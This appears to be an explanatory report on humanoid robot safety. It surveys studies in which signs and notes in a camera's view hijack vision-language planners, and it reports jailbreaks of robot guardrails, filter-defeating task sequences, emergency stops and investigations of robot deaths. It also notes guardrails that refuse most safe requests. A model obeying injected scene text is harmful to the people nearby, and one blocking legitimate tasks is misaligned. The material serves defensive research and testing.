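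Whether a sign worked could depend on its appearance as well as its wording. In one example, GPT-4o correctly kept the car still despite a one-word sign, but output a command to go when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. A casual attacker might therefore fail at the first attempt. Burbano and colleagues assume a better-prepared attacker who knows the maker's standing instructions to the model and can test signs on it beforehand. This is plausible for a robot that uses a popular commercial model, but less so for one with a private model that outsiders can't query.

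The researchers also printed signs on paper and placed them in view of a small robotic car. A model used each camera image to determine whether the car should continue or stop. The attack succeeded in up to 87% of trials, which is some of the best evidence that it works with real paper and a real camera. But the car had only a few simple commands, whereas a humanoid following a harmful order would have to find an object, pick it up and bring it close to someone.

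Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, placed text on whiteboards and other objects in a real office, a real home and a suburban street, and asked models to describe what they saw. GPT-4o-mini's description followed the text in 55.8% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 52.3%. Li and Chen made most of the 216 images by blurring, cropping, rotating or recolouring others. If they altered every photograph in all five ways they list, there were only 36 originals.

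No robot acted on these descriptions, but a false description could cause an injury even if it contained no order. Li and Chen give the example of an attacker who wants a model to describe a staircase as a flat, walkable area. A two-legged robot whose planner relied on that description could fall down the stairs, possibly onto someone below.

### Does the model notice the note, and does it obey?

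*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why these attacks succeed, using a harmless sorting task. The researchers photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets, then gave each photograph to a VLM with a command such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. The model had to name an item and a basket, list the steps and briefly explain its decision.

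A paper note lay below the baskets in every photograph. It carried one of 20 misleading texts or, as a control, a friendly greeting. The researchers used three models, three layouts and three versions of the command, and repeated each combination ten times:

3 × 3 × 3 × 21 × 10 = 5,670 trials

The misleading notes worked in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never changed the result. Liu and colleagues' survey lists this study as a real-robot test, but the models saw only still photographs, and the robot arm beside the table did not carry out the models' plans.

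Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator, a system or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, but in no more than 13% with Qwen. Notes that contradicted the command had more moderate success.

Some notes were meant to change the sorting rule. They never worked unless the command itself stated a rule. When it did, they worked in 38% of trials with Gemini, 20% with GPT-4o and 6% with Qwen. A detailed command was less safe here because it included a rule that a note could change. The notes' overall success rate with Gemini was 21.3% with the vaguest command and 41.2% with the most detailed one.

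Samarakoon and colleagues then searched the models' explanations for references to the note. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model had mentioned it. This allowed them to split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it obeys

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys after mentioning it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
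| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The attack had similar success rates against GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. Gemini mentioned the note more often but was also more likely to reject it after mentioning it. GPT-4o usually didn't mention the note, but followed it about three-quarters of the time when it did. If GPT-4o mentioned notes as often as Gemini and still followed them at the same rate, the attack's success rate would rise to about 40%. Better reading could therefore make a robot easier to mislead unless its developers also teach it when to disregard what it reads.

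Whether a model mentions the note is only a rough measure of whether it noticed the note. The required answer put the explanation last, after the choice of basket, so a model could have read the note and left it out. Chang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could detect more than 80% of the text placed on images when asked to look for it, so failing to mention the note is weak evidence that a model could not see it. Researchers could check whether a model can see the note by showing it the same photograph in another trial and asking it to read out all the text.

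Qwen's good result also calls for caution, because Qwen3-VL-32B was the hardest model to mislead in the sorting task, but Qwen3-VL-Plus, from the same family, was the easiest in Li and colleagues' simulated homes. Li and colleagues had refined their texts with another Qwen model, which may have made the texts more effective against Qwen3-VL-Plus, and their robot had no instruction from an owner that competed with the texts. The two models may also behave differently. A robot maker should test the exact model it plans to use, with the kinds of commands owners will give.

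### Three defences

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three ways of protecting the planner, each against all 20 notes.

| Success rate of misleading notes | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

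The easiest defence to add is a standing instruction that tells the model to ignore text in the scene and follow only the operator. It stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemini but was less reliable with GPT-4o. When the command stated a sorting rule, two of the notes still misled GPT-4o in every trial.

Li and Chen got much worse results from a similar instruction. In their virtual buildings, it reduced the attack's success rate from 63% to 49% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 65% to 43% for GPT-4o-mini. Their task may explain part of the difference, since describing a room can include describing its signs. They also asked a model to output a code word whenever an image contained instructions. It missed every image with an injected sign, apparently because it followed the sign instead of checking for one, and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of the other images.

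For the second check, the same model receives the photograph, the original command and the proposed plan in a fresh conversation, and corrects the plan if it does not follow the command. This catches most errors, but the checker receives the same note as the planner. The remaining failures mostly involved notes that claimed safety or operator authority. Makers could test a checker that receives no photograph, or one with the text removed, but it would then have less information about real dangers in the room.

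Masking uses text-recognition software to find words in the picture and cover them with a plain colour before the picture goes to the planner. It stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. The conditions were favourable, because the note was on a flat table under a fixed camera and always in the same place. When a robot walks through a house, its camera would pick up text at odd angles, partly hidden and in poor light, and any words the software missed would reach the planner.

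All three defences left the models as good at sorting fruit as before. But sorting fruit doesn't require reading, so this test could not show what a robot loses when it ignores text. Samarakoon and colleagues mention medicine labels, kitchen packaging and warehouse shelves as cases where the loss would matter.

Software that screens for harmful content helps less. In Li and colleagues' simulated homes, attacks succeeded 75% of the time without these defences, 52% with a safety filter called Qwen3Guard, and 65% with another published defence. Published defences against this kind of attack are also fairly rare. About five of the 61 defence records in Liu and colleagues' survey cover text or other meaningful objects in the scene.

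### The wet-paint problem

Chang and colleagues used a small robot arm controlled by GPT-4o to show how ignoring signs can cause problems. A user who was unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet and nobody should touch it asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box. The unprotected model planned to move the rabbit despite the warning. In another demonstration, the same kind of system refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the word "stop".

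A robot with text masked from its view would also pick up the rabbit. In a home, the unread warning might concern a broken gas ring, a bottle of bleach or a patient who must not eat before an operation. Chang and colleagues measured this problem in AI agents that edit images, where the helpful text included copyright notices and requests not to alter the picture. A filter that removed all instructions from the image reduced obedience to both misleading and helpful text to zero. The percentages may be different for robots, but a robot's planner can't follow a warning if a filter has removed it.

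Models can ignore useful warnings even when no filter removes them. In one of these image-editing tests, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the helpful text. GPT-4o followed 8% of the misleading text and 65% of the helpful text. A safety test that contained only misleading signs would rank GPT-5 first and would not reveal this weakness.

Chang and colleagues propose splitting the work between three calls to a model. One call lists all the text and symbols in the image, another judges whether they are legitimate warnings or attempts to change the task, and the last makes the plan. With GPT-4o, misleading text succeeded less than 6% of the time across seven styles of injection, while the agent still followed 81% to 100% of the helpful text. Most of the other models also did well, but one small DeepSeek model followed only 38% of the helpful text. In demonstrations,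 the robot arm handled both the wet paint and the artwork correctly, but the number of trials was not reported.

Three calls take longer than one, and the delay may be acceptable before a robot starts a task but not while its arm is moving towards someone. The judging model also has to read the attacker's words, and Chang and colleagues warn that official-sounding language might sway it. The sorting study found that official-sounding notes were the most effective kind against GPT-4o and Gemini, so its 20 notes would make a good independent test of the three-call design.

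A maker could also limit what any sign can do. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot needs rules about which goals, skills and safety settings text in the scene may affect. One sensible rule would let a sign make the robot stop and ask its owner, but never make it start a new task or turn off a protection. Asking is important because in the sorting study a note that merely forbade the right basket often made the model choose a wrong one, whereas stopping to ask would have caused only a delay.

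An attacker can cause harm just by delaying a robot. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how short spoken safety alerts can halt a robot whose model is working as intended. When defences suppressed the sudden stops, the robots instead raised false alerts, kept acknowledging the warning or waited. A printed warning could have the same effect. The right response depends on the task. A robot carrying laundry can safely wait for its owner, but one supporting someone on the stairs has to finish the movement first.

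### Projected text, newer models and humanoids

Li and colleagues list projecting text as one method an attacker could use, but they added their text to simulated images with software. There appears to be no published trial of projecting an order in front of a real robot. Bright rooms wash out projected letters, uneven surfaces distort them, and a moving robot may have them in view for only a moment.

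Li and Chen's physical signs succeeded 43% to 50% of the time outdoors and 56% to 76% in the home, and they think uncontrolled lighting was one reason for the gap. Blur from camera movement mattered less, and success stayed around 55% to 57% in their virtual buildings. A projector test would be easy to run with the same rooms and questions. Its results would also matter to investigators, because a projected message leaves nothing on the wall and the robot's own images might be the only record of it.

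The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Most of the studies used GPT-4o, and the newest models Chang and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the studies of written orders described here covers the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest evidence for a 2026 model is the camera part of BT6's robot-dog demonstration, but it came without trial counts, so it can't show whether newer models resist such attacks better than older ones.

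There is even less evidence about VLAs. About ten of the 58 attack records in Liu and colleagues' survey involve text or other meaningful objects in the scene. Only one concerns a VLA, and it uses an object as a trigger learned in training. A written note might have little effect on a VLA that has learned mainly from demonstrations of movement, but one that also plans in language might be as easy to mislead as the VLMs in these studies.

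The largest gap is injury, because AI2-THOR can show a simulated robot putting a knife in a microwave but doesn't simulate burns or wounds. Many harmful plans would fail on a real machine because the robot couldn't reach the object or lacked the necessary skill. Others would require only a simple action, such as walking forward at the top of a staircase.

A good experiment would give a current humanoid an ordinary chore in a mock kitchen with a crash-test dummy nearby. Researchers would change only the text in the room, using no sign, an irrelevant sign, a true warning or a misleading order, and would test each sign both on paper and projected. They could record whether the model read the text, whether the plan changed, whether the robot started the new movement, and whether it touched the dummy. They could publish those four counts for each model so that makers could compare defences, but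 withhold the wording of the misleading signs so that attackers could not reuse it.

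## Would the robot's own safety systems prevent an injury?

A humanoid's safety systems would prevent some injuries, but none of them deals with all five causes of a harmful movement, and an intruder with root access could switch most of them off. A robot may have up to five layers of protection against a bad command: the AI model's refusals, guardrail software that checks requests and plans, a safety filter that alters movements, limits on force and speed in separate hardware, and the emergency stop.

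| Layer | Causes it can stop | Could root access switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the AI model | Some misuse and some injected instructions | Yes, because the intruder can send commands without using the model |
| Guardrail software | Misuse, injected instructions and harmful choices that show up in a request or plan | Yes, or the intruder can go around it |
| Safety filter | Collisions from any cause, if the command passes through the filter | Yes, if it runs on a computer the intruder controls |
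| Force and speed limits in separate hardware | Hard or fast blows from any cause | Not from the main computer alone, if the hardware is truly separate |
| Emergency stop | Any cause, if someone presses it in time | Not if it cuts power through its own wiring, but yes if it only asks the software to stop |

There appears to be no published test in which someone with root access tried to defeat all five layers on one humanoid, so the last column is based on how engineers connect the parts, not on experiments.

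### Refusals, and software that screens requests

Refusals are unreliable when a language model controls a robot, and some robots can't refuse at all. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested two VLAs that output only movements and so have no way to decline. They gave each model ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen and attached a harmless or harmful reason, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. π0.5 completed 97% of runs with a harmless reason and 95% to 97% with a harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT failed every time the instruction included either kind of reason, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. Someone who tested only harmful requests could mistake those failures for caution.

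A maker can put screening software in front of such a model. Karne and Balaji tested three programs that read the instruction and flag harmful ones. When the user stated the harm bluntly, the programs flagged 92% to 98% of instructions. When the user only implied it, they flagged at most 6%, although human readers recognised the intent in 82% of the same instructions. In 87% to 95% of the runs with implied harm, π0.5 finished the task without triggering an alarm. Stricter settings helped, but to catch even half of these runs, most of the programs also had to flag about a tenth of harmless robot instructions.

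The test was also easier for the screening software than real use would be, because a person who wants to poison a dog doesn't need to tell the robot why. Without the reason, the instruction is the same as a harmless one. Software that checks only the words can't distinguish the two; it would need information about what is in the bowl and who will eat from it.

### Software that checks the plan

Other guardrails check the robot's planned actions. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard. The robot's designer first writes a few general rules, such as not physically harming anyone. A separate LLM, which never receives the user's words, uses these rules and the robot's map of rooms, objects and people to write specific constraints, such as not driving to the spot where someone is standing. An ordinary program then compares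 each step of the plan with the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the robot follows the constraints instead.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last step always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, but the LLM can still write the wrong constraints, which is how the failures occurred. To write the right ones in some trials, the LLM had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

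In simulation, the jailbreak program RoboPAIR got a robot to carry out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state, the figure was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and none with it. The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard on. In one set of trials, removing the LLM's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

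RoboGuard needs an accurate map. If the cameras miss a person, or an intruder deletes that person from the map, the LLM lacks the information to write a constraint about them.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* compared six guardrails in the same simulated homes, with GPT-4o as the planner. The researchers used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones disguised with five kinds of jailbreak.

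| Guardrail | When it checks | Unsafe requests that ended in harm | Time on safe tasks, relative to no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 47.7% | 1 |
| AgentSpec | Before each movement | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| RoboGuard | After planning | 23.9% | 2.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | Before planning | 20.1% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard, text only | Before planning | 19.7% | About 1 |
| MADRA | Before planning | 13.4% | 2.67 |
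| RoboSafe | Before each movement | 5.8% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe's low figure is misleading because the guardrail also blocked 91% of safe requests. The robot finished 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without any guardrail, so an owner would probably switch RoboSafe off within a day. AgentSpec blocked only 3% of safe requests but prevented the least harm.

RoboGuard allowed about ten times as much harm in this benchmark as in its own study. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Its developers tested it on a robot that drives around inspecting things, while the benchmark's household robot has 17 skills and can start fires or poison someone. Guardrails for humanoids therefore need to be tested on the chores humanoids do.

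When checking plans, the guardrail Llama Guard missed 44% of unsafe requests when it had only text and 66% when it also had the camera image. The researchers suggest that an image full of harmless household objects may weaken the effect of warning signs in the text. Makers face a difficult choice, because a guardrail that uses only text can't detect a child standing beside the stove.

Guardrails for VLAs have to monitor the robot as it moves, because there may be no written plan to check. *RedVLA* (2026) describes a guardrail that reduced the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it had been trained on. On unfamiliar tasks, the rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and the robot's success at harmless work dropped by 10 percentage points. An owner who keeps giving the robot new tasks would mostly get the weaker protection.

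Guardrails can stop misuse, injected instructions and some harmful choices by the planner, but not a fault in a joint controller or an intruder who sends commands straight to the motors. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) quotes Hamed Hassani, who worked on RoboGuard: "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." His team recommends checks at several stages, training data about safety and clearer rules for the model.

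Speed is another reason to use several layers. RoboSafe's checks took about 23 seconds per safe task, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* puts language-based checks at about one per second. An arm can travel a metre in a second. Preventing a collision requires a much faster calculation based on distances and speeds instead of words.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter receives the command that the controller intended and passes it on unchanged if it is safe. Otherwise it finds the safe command closest to the intended one. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, write the calculation in roughly this form:

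choose u in U to minimise ‖u − u_ref‖², subject to dφ/dt ≤ −D

Here u_ref is the intended command and U is the set of commands the motors can carry out. φ is a danger score that is positive when the robot is too close to something. D, which Bao and colleagues call the escape rate, is how fast the filter requires that score to fall.

In the simplest version, φ is the required gap minus the actual gap. If the robot should stay 10 cm from a person and is only 7 cm away, φ is 3 cm, and the robot can lower it only by moving away. Suppose D is 0.1 m/s and the controller commands the arm to advance at 0.5 m/s. The filter replaces that command with the closest permitted one, which is to retreat at 0.1 m/s.

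Bao and colleagues tested seven filters, which differ mainly in how they set D. The Safe Set Algorithm requires the same rate of retreat whenever the robot is too close, while the Sublevel Safe Set requires a faster retreat the further the robot has intruded. A control barrier function also acts before the robot is too close, by limiting how quickly it may approach. Each of these three has a relaxed version that allows small violations when the robot can't satisfy every requirement at once. The seventh filter calculates the smallest violation it must allow, then picks the command closest to the intended one.

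A filter of this kind doesn't depend on why a command is dangerous, so it can prevent a collision caused by a planning error, a malicious owner or a sign on the wall. But it protects only against contact it has been programmed to avoid, and wouldn't stop a robot from pouring boiling water over someone while keeping the required distance. It is also ordinary software, so someone with root access could turn it off or set that distance to zero.

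### Retreating too slowly, or faster than the motors allow

A moving arm can't reverse instantly, so a practical filter includes speed in its danger score. Let d be the gap, v the rate at which it changes, which is negative while the arm approaches, and a the rate at which v changes. A common score is

φ = d_min − d − kv

where d_min is the required gap and k is a setting that determines how much speed counts. The rule that φ must fall at rate D or faster then becomes

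v + ka ≥ D

An arm that is braking hard can satisfy this rule while v is still negative, so the danger score can fall while the gap is still shrinking.

Suppose someone leans towards the robot, and the filter first reacts when the arm is 5 cm from their head and approaching at 1 m/s. With k at 0.2 seconds and D at 0.6 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² is enough to satisfy the rule, because −1 + 0.2 × 8 = 0.6. The distance the arm needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its braking:

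1² / (2 × 8) = 0.0625 m

The arm needs 6.25 cm to stop but has only 5 cm, so it hits the person at about 0.45 m/s even though it has complied with the filter throughout. If its effective mass were 3 kg, the force on the forehead would be about 230 N, well above the 130 N limit.

Requiring a faster retreat would not prevent the collision if the motors cannot brake hard enough. Stopping within 5 cm takes 10 m/s² of braking, and setting D to 1 m/s would require that much at the start. If the motors can deliver only 8 m/s² in the arm's current position, no available command satisfies the rule and the calculation has no answer. A relaxed filter would produce a command by weakening the requirement, but the arm would still hit the person.

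Bao and colleagues express the general condition for a single obstacle as

C ≥ D + f

where C is the fastest fall in the danger score that the motors can produce, and f is the rate at which the score would rise without their help. C changes with the position of the arm. With several obstacles, the condition can hold for each one separately and still leave the robot without a safe command, because moving the elbow away from a wall may push the hand towards a patient.

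One of their simulated collisions shows how hard it is to choose D. A robot moving its right arm past an obstacle in front of its chest hit the obstacle because the filter required too slow a retreat. Raising D prevented the collision, but raising it further brought the failure back, because the part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed during the movement, including from the wrist to the elbow, and some parts couldn't retreat as fast as the filter required. The workable range of D was narrow, and it would be different for another task or obstacle.

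These filters also calculate only the next command, so they may avoid one collision by moving the arm into a position from which it can't avoid another.

### Harmless requests in a harmful order

Someone can cause these failures on purpose, using only requests that the robot should accept. Bao and colleagues describe a hospital robot that is delivering medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The robot adds the request to its schedule. Both tasks are safe on their own, so a guardrail that checks for harmful requests wouldn't block either of them. But the detour leaves the robot's body in a position or movement from which its filter can't protect it during the original task.

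They first looked for such cases in simulated scenes with one obstacle, and found collisions under all seven filters. They then tested one randomly chosen case for each filter on the upper body of a real Unitree G1, and the robot failed in the same way each time. This shows that the weakness exists outside the simulator, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often it would occur.

The simulated scenes may also have given the robot unusually little room. The paper lists the smallest gap between the robot and the obstacle in each original, harmless task as 0.02 to 0.27 cm. If that unit is right, the robot passed within 3 mm of the obstacle even when nobody interfered, and a wider margin might have prevented some of the collisions.

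In a larger simulated test, software that learned from its earlier attempts found a harmful extra request in 3,277 of 5,000 trials, or 65.5%. Choosing extra requests at random found one in 1,760 trials, or 35.2%. The software therefore found 1.86 times as many attacks, although the paper's abstract says three times as many. The paper's text also mentions 35 scenarios, while its table lists 40. The table is more reliable, because 40 scenarios with 125 trials each make 5,000.

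The researchers chose these scenarios because they were vulnerable, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary rooms. They also counted it as a failure when a robot got stuck without hitting anything. The figure for random requests is still worrying, because in a badly arranged room, two people who mean no harm might cause the same collision by chance.

A deliberate attacker would need a lot of information. Bao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which filter the robot uses and all its settings, where every obstacle is, and where the target task starts and ends. The attacker could learn the settings by buying the same model and taking its software apart, and could observe a public room in person. The robot must also accept new tasks mid-schedule. The study left out errors in the robot's perception, which might spoil a carefully planned attack. The real-world tests involved stationary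 objects, so the results may not apply to people, who move.

According to the paper's ethics statement, makers have not yet built these filters into the standard configuration of their humanoids, so there is time to fix them before people rely on them at home. The simplest defence Bao and colleagues propose is to stop users from inserting a request into tasks the robot has already scheduled. This would be a small inconvenience in a home but a larger one in a busy hospital. They also suggest filters that adjust their settings to the task and room, and a monitor that halts the robot after a collision, though the monitor can only limit the damage.

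The more complete solution is a filter that predicts the robot's motion several steps ahead and blocks any move that would leave it with no safe way out. Building such a filter for a whole humanoid is still an open research problem.

### Limits in separate hardware

Motor electronics can limit current, which limits how hard a joint can push. A separate safety controller can also stop the robot if its joints move too fast. Because these hardware limits apply whatever the main computer commands, they are the most useful layer of protection against intrusion, as long as the main computer can't rewrite them or the firmware that enforces them.

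Agility Robotics' Digit has a separate safety controller, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Its safety functions meet performance level d, the second-highest of five grades for the reliability of safety equipment. The controller is a fairly recent addition. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop for this kind of protection.

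The G1 is less well equipped. Its onboard computer is not safety-rated, so Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens could not certify any safety function that depended on it (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

Reliability grades also don't measure how long a safety system would withstand someone trying to disable it. Ding and colleagues cite a conventional Siemens emergency-stop system with an estimated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. That estimate covers only components that fail by chance or from a shared cause.

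Setting the speed limit is the harder problem. An arm slow enough to keep a blow to the forehead within the contact limit would be too slow for most household work. A maker could allow higher speeds when nobody is near, but the protection would then depend on how well the robot detects people. Tangermann reports that Digit 5 uses a dedicated Nvidia computer for this detection. CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system* adds that Nvidia has a laboratory that prepares such systems for certification by outside bodies. Buyers have reason to ask whether that certification covers deliberate interference with the cameras.

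No limit on the motors would soften a fall, because gravity does the work.

### Why a balancing robot can't simply lose power

On most factory machines, an emergency stop cuts the power. The machine coasts or brakes to a standstill and needs no software to remain safe. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls on whatever is beside it. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because the usual safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless.

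A Category 0 stop removes a robot's power immediately, while a Category 1 stop keeps the power on as the machine slows down and then removes it. Automation World lists a Category 1 stop for Agility Robotics' Digit, which also has emergency-stop buttons on its body and on a wireless handheld controller. When Digit 5 detects someone nearby, it may move out of the way, stand still or sit down.

Ding and colleagues built a controlled stop for a G1 that carried small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. When a person crossed a light beam at the open side, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless message, and the robot's balance software brought it to a standing halt with its motors still on. The researchers also broke the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

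They put the worst-case time between a person crossing the beam and the robot standing still at about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's stopping movement takes up to 1 second. This total seems to leave out the longest wireless delay the system permits, 0.192 seconds, which would bring it to nearly 1.3 seconds. At the walking speed safety engineers assume, 1.6 m/s, a person could cover about 2 metres in that time. The light beam can be placed further away in a factory, but few kitchens have room for that.

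A robot can't always stop at once without falling. If it has one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. Braking too abruptly can also tip it over, so the fastest stop may be more dangerous than a slightly slower one.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, describes a neural network trained on simulated stops. The network monitors the robot continuously and can trigger a stop early if it predicts that the robot is about to enter a state from which it couldn't stop safely. On a real G1, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but misclassified 30.0% of the safe ones, so it would often have interrupted the robot unnecessarily. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up or putting down objects, because its arms could hit something.

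The paper overstates its result when it argues that more than 99% accuracy on unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, an industrial safety grade. In simulation, the network reached that accuracy only with a setting that misjudged 38% of safe states. A safety grade also depends on how often the hardware and software fail, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure. Three of the paper's Siemens researchers later worked on the more cautious fail-passive study, which states that such a monitor cannot by itself support certification.

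Deliberate attacks make it harder to choose how a robot should stop in an emergency. An intruder can't block a hard-wired power cut, but the cut may drop a 60 kg machine on the person who pressed the button. A controlled stop avoids the fall, but it needs balance software that the intruder may have altered. Makers could combine the two by sending the software a command for a controlled stop and having a separate timer cut the power a second or two later, whatever the software does, so that an intruder could delay the stop only briefly. A humanoid on a wide, stable wheeled base avoids most of this problem, which is a good reason to prefer one in a home with small children.

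Every emergency stop also depends on someone or something triggering it. A person pinned against a wall by the robot would struggle to reach a button on its back, and nobody will press the button if they don't notice that the robot is handing out the wrong pills.

### The planned standard, ISO 25785-1

No finished international standard sets out how a balancing robot should stop. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its record of the proposal for one that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. The main standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

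ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation, which is an early stage. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

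The standard will cover only robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a shopping centre or theme park. It also excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The draft's scope includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but the published summary doesn't mention hacking. The committee could address hacking by requiring that the robot's stop function still work when an intruder controls the main computer.

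ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, applies to robots in homes. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), was still unpublished in spring 2026.

China may move faster. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reported on 2 December that the industry ministry was inviting comments on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one each on mechanical and electrical safety. Another standard, on ethical design, would require a robot to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The report mentions care for children and older people at home, which ISO 25785-1 leaves out. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start writing these standards, so binding requirements are still some way off.

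Research has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety. Fewer covered cybersecurity or standards.

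## How is the cause of a death by robot investigated?

If a robot kills someone at work, a safety agency usually leads the investigation. In a private home, the police would. Neither is likely to check whether the robot was hacked unless something suggests it. No humanoid is known to have caused a death, so the best guides are deaths involving factory robots, a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, and accidents that researchers have staged with volunteers.

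### An investigation at work

Suppose a humanoid crushes a worker against a shelf in an American warehouse. The police secure the scene and look for signs of a crime, while a coroner or medical examiner determines which injury killed the worker. If the death looks like an accident, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or an equivalent state agency leads the investigation. The inspector can enter the site, question staff and demand records, mainly to find out whether the employer broke safety rules.

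Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts factory in Michigan. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* describes her husband's lawsuit over her death. According to the suit, she was inspecting machinery on 7 July 2015 in an area where trailer-hitch parts were assembled when a robot entered the section where she was working and crushed her head while trying to place a hitch assembly in a fixture.

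Food Manufacturing reports that the safety investigation found the company was not using lockout when Holbrook entered the robots' enclosure. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and locking the switch so nobody can restart it while someone is inside. OSHA fined the company $7,000 in January 2016. The article describes an investigation of nearly eight months, but the fine came less than seven months after the death.

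Lockout would have protected Holbrook whatever made the robot move. Its absence was enough to prove a violation but did not explain why the robot entered her section. Her husband's lawyer was still trying to investigate when the family sued five companies connected with the equipment. The factory had not let him in to inspect the area, 12 News reports. According to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a federal judge cleared one robot maker in August 2019, four years after the death, because none of its machines were involved.

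Official accounts of other deaths are often short. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces one from March 2018. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor, asked the operator to restart the equipment, and watched three robots complete two cycles safely. During the third cycle, the employee entered one robot's area, and the robot came down and pushed the employee's head onto a sharp probe. The sequence of events is clear, but an investigator who suspected tampering would also need the program that was running, a list of recent changes to it, and the command that sent the robot down.

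The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, and seven states that work with it also investigate some deaths. According to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, these teams look for factors that contributed to a death and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. In an early case, a robot crushed a die-casting operator against a fixed pole. CDC (1985), a report from NIOSH's parent agency, found that neither the operator nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole. Such inquiries are good at identifying physical hazards like this one, but investigators need different skills to find evidence of hacking, such as a stolen password.

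### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

The most careful US count is Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Layne, who worked at NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. The census draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, government records and news stories, and usually requires at least two documents for each death.

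Layne found 41 deaths. In 32, the description mentioned direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases. These figures are of little use for estimating how often a humanoid might kill a customer or a child, because the typical victim was a factory worker close to a stationary machine.

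The true number is probably higher than 41. The official injury codes had no category for robots, and Layne's search left out words such as "manipulator". NIOSH had earlier announced 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). The two counts probably used different definitions of a robot. No newer national count appears to exist, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), a web page updated in October 2026, still cites Layne's.

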